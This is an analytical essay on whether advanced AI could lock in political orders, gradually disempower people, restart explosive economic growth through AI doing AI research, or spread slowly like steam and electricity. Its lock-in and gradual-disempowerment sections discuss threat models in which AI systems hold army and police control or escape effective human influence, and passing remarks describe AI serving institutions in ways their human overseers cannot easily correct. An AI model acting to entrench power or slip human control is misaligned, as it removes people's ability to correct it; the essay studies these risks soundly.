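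Nearly every country eventually abolished slavery, but these were not independent decisions. Brazil closed its slave trade in 1850 after British warships entered its ports. Enslaved people also fought to end slavery themselves, most successfully in Haiti, where they began a revolt in 1791 and won independence in 1804. Without the British campaigners, the world might therefore have abolished slavery later and less completely, which is a weaker claim than that it would never have done so. MacAskill's claim that abolition was not guaranteed is better supported than his suggestion about how likely the alternative was.

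Abolition could also have been temporary. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802 in most places where he could, and it was not abolished again until 1848. The first abolition left planters with land, influence and a strong reason to reverse it. The later ones lasted partly because slaveholders lost their power and partly because other countries had by then turned against slavery. Even so, the International Labour Organization estimated that nearly 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

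### Could AI preserve a political order?

Nobody has ever been able to protect a set of values from change indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make this possible, perhaps for millions of years or more. They consider a feature of the world locked in once its long-run outcome is much less uncertain than before. A locked-in society could therefore still change, but only within a narrow range.

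MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Past rulers died, could not fully control what the next generation believed, and had to deal with rebels and foreign enemies. In his example, one government or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, gives that system control of the army and police, and stores copies of it in many places. As newer versions learn and change, the original can check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court interprets the Constitution.

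Human societies have always been in flux, but that is a poor guide to the future if the reasons for past change go away. MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles.

Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that living forever does not keep values stable. Companies and nations outlive their members, yet their values change. Software does not age, but it "consistently rots". Hanson adds that lock-in would also require a single power to take over the world. He says the only scenario MacAskill offers in which this seems possible is an AI system improving itself extremely fast, which Hanson doubts.

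The comparison with companies and nations is not decisive, because they change largely as new people replace old ones, and copying an AI system exactly would avoid that. Software mostly stops working because the systems around it change while the file stays the same, and changing circumstances are a problem for lock-in too. An AI system with fixed goals would have to apply them to situations its makers never imagined, and even a faithful copy of Madison could misjudge a question about genetic engineering.

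Hanson's point about rivals is more serious. Competition made guns permanent in Japan, but it also destroyed the order that had restricted them. A locked-in regime would need either no outside rivals or binding agreements with all of them, and it would have to build its AI correctly before relying on it. MacAskill suggests that countries could use AI to enforce treaties with each other, but each would need a way to verify the real goals of the others' systems. Karnofsky, who has argued that lock-in could make this the most important century in history, calls his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*. AI might remove real obstacles to permanence, but the argument for lock-in does not establish that anyone could remove all of them at once.

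### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control of their societies without anyone seizing it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and workers. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions that keep relying on people will lose out to those that do not. AI could also come to produce most of what people read and watch, and so influence what they want. Each of these changes could speed up the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrict those companies.

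*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could remain numerous and well off throughout this process. It defines their loss of influence as permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining it.

The British monarchy shows that formal power can outlast real power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. His predecessors lost that power through open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

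*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, some people will keep power. Wages might disappear, but the income would go to the machines' owners, who could use AI to invest it. The heads of governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. The likely result is extreme concentration of power in a small group, which is, by the essay's estimate, about ten times as likely as everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI.

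This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose influence, but most people would lose theirs either way. The objection also assumes that AI systems would be loyal to particular people. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* replies that states and corporations pursue their own goals, and that giving every person a loyal AI representative would help only somewhat. A ministry's AI system might serve the ministry more faithfully than it served any minister. The minister could in principle change the system's instructions, but might find that hard if every rival ministry was using a similar system to compete for money and influence.

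*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) instead criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. They include many ways one harm makes another worse, but no strikes, protests or political movements that might stop the process. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

When people have successfully resisted unwelcome changes, it has often been because someone needed their cooperation. English landowners needed labourers after the Black Death, and the East German government needed police willing to attack crowds. People who waited to resist until AI systems did most of the work and policing would have much less cooperation to withhold.

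## Could AI restart the feedback behind earlier accelerations?

If AI could replace human workers and researchers, most growth models imply that economic growth would accelerate again. The speed of that acceleration is much less certain, because a few slow tasks could hold back all the others. AI already seems to have helped one leading company, Anthropic, improve its models about twice as fast as before, but the feedback that sped up past growth ran through the whole economy.

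### Buying researchers

In Kremer's model, higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This feedback broke down once richer families began to have fewer children. A growing economy could still buy more machines, but most machines are of little use without more people to run them, just as a fourth laptop would not help a programmer who already has three get more done.

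If AI could do the programmer's job, and the scientist's, higher output could buy more researchers again. Companies would spend their extra income on chips, run more AI researchers on them, and use the resulting ideas to produce still more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, sets out this argument in detail and compares three periods:

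| Period | What extra output brings | World economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people | Accelerates |
| 1880 to the present | Richer and better-educated people | Stays roughly constant |
| After AI can replace workers | More AI systems | Accelerates, if the theory is right |

Davidson considers the objection that this is just another claim that "this time is different". He accepts that it is in one respect, since research on AI would have to pay off far better than most research has over the past century. But he thinks AI would restore a pattern that was normal for most of history, when higher output increased the supply of labour.

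### When would growth accelerate?

A simple version of the standard growth model shows what the argument requires. Let output be

Y = A × Xᵃ

Here Y is output and A is the level of technology. X is the stock of everything that output can buy more of, such as machines. The exponent a measures how strongly output depends on X, so that doubling X with technology unchanged multiplies output by 2ᵃ. If a is below 1, output also depends on something that money can't readily increase, such as land or human labour.

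Now suppose that a fixed share of X does research, and that doubling research effort eventually doubles technology r times, where r can be a fraction. When X doubles, output then doubles a + r times in total. Growth accelerates if

a + r > 1

In that case output grows by a larger proportion than X, so the economy can pay for the next doubling of X sooner. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − a − r) times as long as the one before.

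In rich countries today, owners of machines, buildings and other capital receive roughly 40% of income, so a is about 0.4. For r, a value of 0.3 is close to what Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found for the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The sum is 0.7, and even that is generous, because machines cannot yet do most research. If AI and robots could do all human work, X would include workers as well as machines, and a might rise to 0.9, with the remainder due to land and natural resources. The sum would then be 1.2. If the first doubling takes 20 years in both cases, and technology responds immediately, the next few take:

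| Doubling of X | Years, with a + r = 0.7 | Years, with a + r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20 | 20 |
| 2nd | 25 | 17 |
| 3rd | 30 | 15 |
| 4th | 37 | 13 |
| 5th | 46 | 11 |

When the sum is 0.7, growth dies out unless something outside the loop sustains it, as population growth and longer schooling did in the twentieth century. When the sum is 1.2, growth accelerates but takes about 130 years to reach 30% a year, the rate that counts as explosive. Explosive growth this century would therefore require both acceleration and an AI workforce that grows fast from the start.

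AI might restart this feedback, because factories can make chips much faster than families can raise children. If a machine that cost $50,000 could do work worth $50,000 a year, it would pay for a second machine within about a year. An economy whose workforce and equipment doubled every two years would immediately grow by more than 30% a year.

AI would not need to match people exactly to restart the feedback. Davidson reports that in many growth models, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour only has to rise above 1, which means that enough equipment, perhaps a very large amount, can replace any worker. These include models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the past century.

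Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the debate in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argue that explosive growth could come from the feedback itself, from rapid growth of an AI workforce, or from a large one-off gain in output if AI takes over many tasks within a few years. They consider nine objections and find most unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. The questions they leave open include how strictly governments would regulate AI and how much physical limits would slow production.

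### Davidson's odds

In 2021 Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that people would develop such AI in time for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would then follow. Multiplying those minimums gives about 10%, but his overall estimate was around 30%. AI has since improved so quickly that the first estimate looks too low. The main uncertainty now is whether explosive growth would follow once AI can do the work.

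Davidson cited some evidence against his own argument. In the most thorough expert survey he could find, every respondent was 90% sure that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. However, the organisers had shown respondents growth rates only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI. The economist William Nordhaus also checked American data for seven signs that computing was pushing the economy towards explosive growth. He found no evidence of five, and the other two were changing so slowly that they pointed to explosive growth in about 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth would come before 2040. But Nordhaus's data ended around 2014, well before companies had AI systems that could do much of their work.

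Davidson expected growth to slow without advanced AI, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers will slow with it. He therefore thought steady growth at today's rate until 2100 was less likely than it looks.

### Can software improve itself?

New chip factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can install better software in an afternoon. This has led some researchers to study a smaller feedback loop that needs no extra hardware. In this loop, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems to do research, and those systems then find still better algorithms.

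Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published in 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Because the hardware is fixed, progress accelerates only if r by itself is above 1. It can be much higher for software than for the economy as a whole, since software has improved very quickly without an equally rapid rise in the number of researchers.

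In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r was about 1.2 but could be from 0.4 to 3.6. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 1.2, the next two take a little over five months and a little under five. If r is 0.4, they take 17 months and four years. The existing estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether progress would keep accelerating or almost stop. Davidson and Houlden thought that such a loop had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

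### The tasks that stay slow

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that progress may depend on whatever is essential but hard to improve. For example, tractors and fertiliser made food so cheap that rich countries now spend a small share of their money on it, so further gains in farming add little to total output.

Tasks that AI can't do can severely limit growth. Suppose an economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI takes over nine-tenths of the work. Even if everyone moves to the remaining tenth, output can rise at most tenfold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that software makes up about 2% of American output, so if other tasks are bottlenecks of roughly this kind, an infinite supply of software would raise total output by only about 2%.

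Davidson replies that people might eventually automate the remaining tasks or reorganise work so that they aren't needed. Some tasks may remain because customers want a human to do them, as with care for the old. Even if these tasks limit how large the economy can get, it could grow quickly before reaching that limit. An economy growing by 30% a year would grow tenfold in less than nine years. In Aghion and his co-authors' model, automating a fixed set of tasks also speeds up growth only for a time, and lasting faster growth requires continually automating more tasks.

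Recent models give different estimates of how much this matters. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) links spending on chips and software to the range of tasks that AI can do. With its standard settings, growth becomes far faster than any in history before AI can do every task. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti project a much smaller acceleration by measuring how automation has affected growth in parts of the American economy and extending the pattern. In their model, the acceleration makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been.

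Much of this disagreement is about how quickly machines will take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti infer the pace from past machines, each of which could do only a few kinds of work. A single AI system can already write software, translate documents and prove theorems, so the past may be a poor guide. But their point about slow tasks doesn't depend on the pace, because if some essential work stays with people for decades, growth will eventually be limited by how fast they can do it.

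### Harder ideas and slow experiments

New ideas have been getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping computer chips on their usual path of doubling every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This objection is weaker than it seems, because r already accounts for the rising difficulty. With a at 0.9, growth accelerates even if r is only 0.2.

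If the earlier acceleration ended because ideas became harder to find, rather than because families became smaller, a new supply of researchers might fail to restart it. Davidson examined this using several growth models. In those models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had continued to rise with output, even though ideas were getting harder to find. This is some evidence for his view that smaller families ended the acceleration, but it depends on growth theories that he admits are hard to confirm.

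Physical limits are a bigger problem. An AI researcher that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person must still wait five years for the results of a five-year drug trial. Energy supply also grows slowly. Over about fifty years to the early 2020s, world electricity generation rose fivefold, whereas output growing by 30% a year rises fivefold in about six years. More efficient machines could close part of that gap, and some bottlenecks would attract huge investment. But people would still have to find sites, mine copper and get permits, and ordinary businesses would still take time to adopt new technology.

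Davidson gives several reasons to think that an economy could grow this fast anyway. Individual companies sometimes grow by 30% a year, large countries such as China have managed 10% while catching up with richer ones, and populations of living things can grow faster still. None of these examples is very close to the case in question. A fast-growing company hires workers and buys supplies from a much larger economy around it, and China could copy technology that already existed. Bacteria multiply quickly in a dish because someone has already supplied their food. Davidson thought the arguments on both sides were speculative, and put the chance that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth at less than half.

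AI research avoids many of these limits because its experiments run on computers, but it needs a lot of them. If labour and computing power matter equally and each can partly replace the other, ten times as much research labour with the same computing power produces only about 3.2 times as many discoveries (the square root of 10). If researchers need both in fixed proportions, the extra labour produces nothing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) uses data from four AI companies to estimate which case is closer to the truth. Labour and computing power looked like good substitutes under one set of assumptions, but hardly substituted for each other at all under the assumption that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models.

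### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised Claude's work. The figure does not measure how valuable the work was or how much faster it went. Outsiders have had little information of this kind until now, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish it regularly.

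If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, research would speed up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. METR estimates a much larger gain, with Anthropic now improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. According to Globaia, METR found that this gain comes mainly from AI helping human researchers, and that AI cannot yet make very important contributions to the core of model training by itself. The 26% figure measures work that Claude leads, so it would miss most of that help, which may explain the difference.

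METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny reports that they guess AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says they ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the doubling applies to one company and mostly to tasks with clear right answers. Lorica adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests.

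To double overall progress, human researchers would have to work far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) goes through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

- A model's ability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
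- Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings the requirement to about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. But people can badly misjudge their own speed-up. In a 2025 METR trial with much weaker models, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them 20% faster.

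Other researchers get different numbers from similar reasoning. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would double progress, and criticises an earlier Anthropic estimate which implied that about a fortyfold speed-up would be needed. Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much researchers' time savings increase overall progress, because that depends on how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

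The work that AI does least well may limit how much it speeds up research. A reader discussing a post by Kwa, another METR researcher, considers someone who spends half their time coding. If nothing speeds up the other half, and each piece of research needs both, even instant coding can at most double the person's output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a similar limit at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint once Claude was writing so much of it.

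AI is also getting better at the judgment that such limits depend on. The Next Web reports an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The experiment covered single decisions, but a research project requires many in sequence, and mistakes can add up.

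Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. If algorithms matter this much, AI researchers could speed up progress a great deal without waiting for new hardware. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as one would expect if experiments were a bottleneck.

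The main measure in Kaplan's article is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. It also cannot show whether people or AI systems found the better algorithms.

### How forecasters reacted

METR's findings surprised many specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.) Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who projected from the trend in Anthropic's 26% figure that Claude would be leading most of the company's research by mid-2027. This assumes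 that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. Cotra calculates that if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Every author now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and greatly slow development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

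These forecasts are less independent than they look, because METR's work at Anthropic is the main reason for most of the recent changes to them. If that acceleration turns out to be temporary, or particular to Anthropic, several forecasts will be wrong together. The AI Futures Project is also forecasting AI capabilities, not economic growth. It could be right about 2027 while world output keeps growing at an ordinary rate for years, if factories, experiments or the remaining human jobs hold everything else back.

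## Would slow adoption make an AI transformation gradual?

Slow adoption would probably make AI's effect on the whole economy gradual at first. It would do much less to slow a laboratory or an army that uses AI for its own purposes. Most past inventions took decades to change how people worked, but the delays have been getting shorter, and some of their causes may not apply to AI.

### Steam against the water wheel

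James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Sixty years later, Britain still got as much power from water as from steam:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam power for a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap, cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. An owner whose water wheel still worked therefore had little reason to replace it. The paper also reports that Watt's engine burned about 40% as much coal as the earlier Newcomen engine, and that the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned about 40% as much as Watt's. But high-pressure engines needed better boilers,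 and they were not profitable in textile mills until the 1840s.

To estimate how much steam engines added to growth, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by steam's share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper power. Steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, but income from steam engines was only about 0.1% of national income, so this growth added just 0.004 percentage points a year to output per worker.

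Even with the savings included, steam added no more than 0.02 points a year before 1830. It added 0.20 points between 1830 and 1850, and 0.38 between 1850 and 1870, most of it from railways. The peak came 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. The method leaves out benefits that spread to other businesses for free, but Crafts thinks most of those also came after 1850.

Computers and communications equipment had a larger effect much sooner. They added about 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists were puzzled that they could not see computers in the productivity figures. Crafts suggests the real puzzle is why people expected so much.

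### Rebuilding the factory

Edison built power stations in New York and London in 1881, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economist Paul David explained this delay in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes at length in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, a steam-powered factory had one huge engine turning a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand within reach of the belts. At first, owners who bought electric motors kept most of this arrangement. Some replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and others used a motor for each group of machines, a system called group drive.

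The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved steadily forward instead of back and forth. They could also alter one department without stopping the others.

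Few owners would demolish a serviceable factory to get these advantages. Those who wanted a new one needed architects and engineers who could design it, and they had to learn how by working out the details in one industry after another.

The change was quick when it came. Electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Its growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

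David and Wright attribute only part of the productivity gain to electricity. Power companies had also cut their prices, and the First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier, so employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker.

A manufacturer in 1915 might reasonably have concluded from thirty years of experience that electricity would always spread slowly, and would then have been surprised by the following decade. Even so, growth in the 1920s was far from explosive. Total factor productivity across the private economy rose by only about 22% over the decade.

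### Counting the years

Steam and electricity might be unusual, so economists have also compared many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years. Some of their estimates are:

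| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The adoption lag here is the time until a technology arrives in a country, not the time until most people use it. Records of arrival are often missing, so the researchers infer it from how use grows. Use usually climbs steeply at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still very steep suggests a recent arrival. The method gave plausible and precise results for only 57% of the combinations of country and technology.

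The lags have not shortened as much as they appear to in the table. Fink and colleagues count solar power from a laboratory cell at Bell Labs, but they count 4G from its first commercial service, which leaves out its development. Their 4G data also stop in 2023, 14 years after the 2009 launch, so they could not show a fifty-year lag even if some countries were going to take that long. These problems do not explain the shorter lags for the computer and the internet, which are old enough for much longer lags to have appeared.

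The starting date matters just as much for AI. The lag would be more than sixty years counted from 1958, when Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network, but there would be hardly any lag counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

A technology can also arrive early and remain little used. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they get new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies about half as intensively as rich countries on average. 3G and 4G are exceptions, used about as much or more, but Fink and colleagues measure their use by how many people live within reach of a network.

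### A speed limit at every stage

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), makes the best-known argument that AI will follow the older pattern. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

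"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of it. Much of the news about AI concerns invention, but the economic benefits depend on all the later steps.

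Each step has its own speed limit. People take time to learn new tools, and organisations take longer to reorganise, as factory owners did. In a set of slides, Narayanan adds that slow adoption holds back innovation. He argues that AI companies have already used most of what their models can learn from the internet, so the models must now learn by doing real work, which they can do only where people have adopted them. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

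If that is right, each round of progress must wait until people have widely adopted the previous one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out this part of the argument and a possible reply. An AI system trained to a very high level on programming might learn general skills, such as planning, that let it improve quickly at other work with little practice. Nobody knows how far such skills carry over.

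Narayanan and Kapoor have since said more explicitly that their position is conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

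In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative but expect the transformation to move only as fast as people and organisations change. But they think bottlenecks such as clinical trials can be eased, and they want researchers to work out how to speed up drug testing.

They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Those agents do much better when a computer can check the answer, so their success in mathematics is consistent with this result. But Narayanan allows for an exception, AI that improves itself, and many forecasters now expect that within a year or two. If those forecasters are right, the history of electricity will be little help in predicting what follows.

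### Why AI might spread differently

Electricity needed power stations and cables, and cars needed better roads. AI reaches people through existing phones, computers and networks. A company can give a new model to all its staff the day it is released, although they may take much longer to find good uses for it.

AI can also help with its own installation. Factory owners had to wait for a generation of engineers to learn how to use electric motors well, but a hospital adopting AI could ask the system itself to connect to patient records, write training material and suggest a better way to organise the work. Managers would still have to decide who is responsible for mistakes and which departments to close, and those decisions could take as long as they do now.

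New companies could avoid some of the delays in adopting AI. They have no old departments to protect, just as a manufacturer building its first factory in 1920 had no shafts and belts to write off. If new companies could do the same work far more cheaply, established ones would have to change or lose their customers. This pressure would be weaker in hospitals, schools and government offices, where people often cannot go elsewhere.

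Some of AI's effects may not depend on wide adoption. Steam and electricity mattered because thousands of workplaces used them, but the atomic bomb changed international politics when one government had only a handful. A state could gain a large military advantage from AI that finds weaknesses in its rivals' computers, even if its own businesses hardly used AI. A few laboratories could also use AI to speed up AI research, as at least one already does. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply mainly to productivity across the economy, so they would do little to slow either of these developments.

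The blogger oliviahelens also objects, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first without AI being continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity provides stronger support for this than the essay needs, because even that normal technology started slowly and then surged in the 1920s.

### What the figures show so far

Predictions about the pace of change differ widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). But Kapoor and his co-authors note that many heads of AI companies predict a century's worth of progress within a few years. One of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could push American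 unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

More than a billion people now use AI, four years after ChatGPT's release, but businesses have adopted it more slowly. According to US Census Bureau surveys, about 4% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in late 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025.

Many users also use it only a little. A somewhat old estimate in Narayanan's slides is that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%, equivalent to saving about a quarter of the time spent on tasks done with AI.

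Spending on AI has grown faster than forecasters expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July.

That is a little under 0.1% of world output, which is close to steam's share of British income in the late eighteenth century. The first share measures sales and the second measures income from owning engines, but the comparison helps explain why such a fast-growing industry has so little effect on total growth. That could change much sooner than it did with steam, which took more than a century to reach about 2% of national income. If the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would reach 2% of world output in less than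 five years.

National figures do not yet show a transformation. The American economy grew by a little over 2% in 2025, about its average since 2000. Labour productivity grew somewhat faster in 2024 and 2025 than it had in the 2010s, but it has also grown quickly in some earlier years without AI.

The same is true of jobs. American unemployment was a low 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

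The count could be too high or too low. A company with falling sales may blame its layoffs on AI, and one that is replacing people with AI may stop hiring and never announce a layoff. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above trend. For now, AI may therefore be creating about as many jobs as it visibly destroys, though the construction jobs will last only while the building work continues.

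So far, the growth and employment figures fit the slow view better. But they are a weak test, because most people who expect a sudden change think it will come after AI can replace researchers and other skilled workers, which it cannot yet do. Amodei's five-year forecast runs until 2030. An unemployment rate of 4.0% would be much stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor if companies already had AI that could replace these workers and were still changing slowly.

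### Deliberate brakes

Adoption can also be slow because the law requires a person to do the work. In August 2026, Rinehart called this "human-by-law". American airliners must have two pilots, however good the autopilot is, and in 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI. Such rules can keep people employed long after a machine could do their jobs. Some protect the public, while others mainly protect a profession. Kapoor and colleagues think resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, is holding back real benefits.

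Britain once had a rule like this for road vehicles. In 1865 Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every steam-powered road vehicle, and set a speed limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament dropped the walker requirement for light vehicles only in 1896, when French and German companies were already selling cars. The law delayed motoring in Britain for decades, but engineers elsewhere kept improving the car.

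Laws about who may drive, prescribe or give legal advice can slow the adoption of AI, but they would hardly affect what AI companies do with their own models. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting the technology itself. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want AI companies to agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limit would rise over time, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each level.

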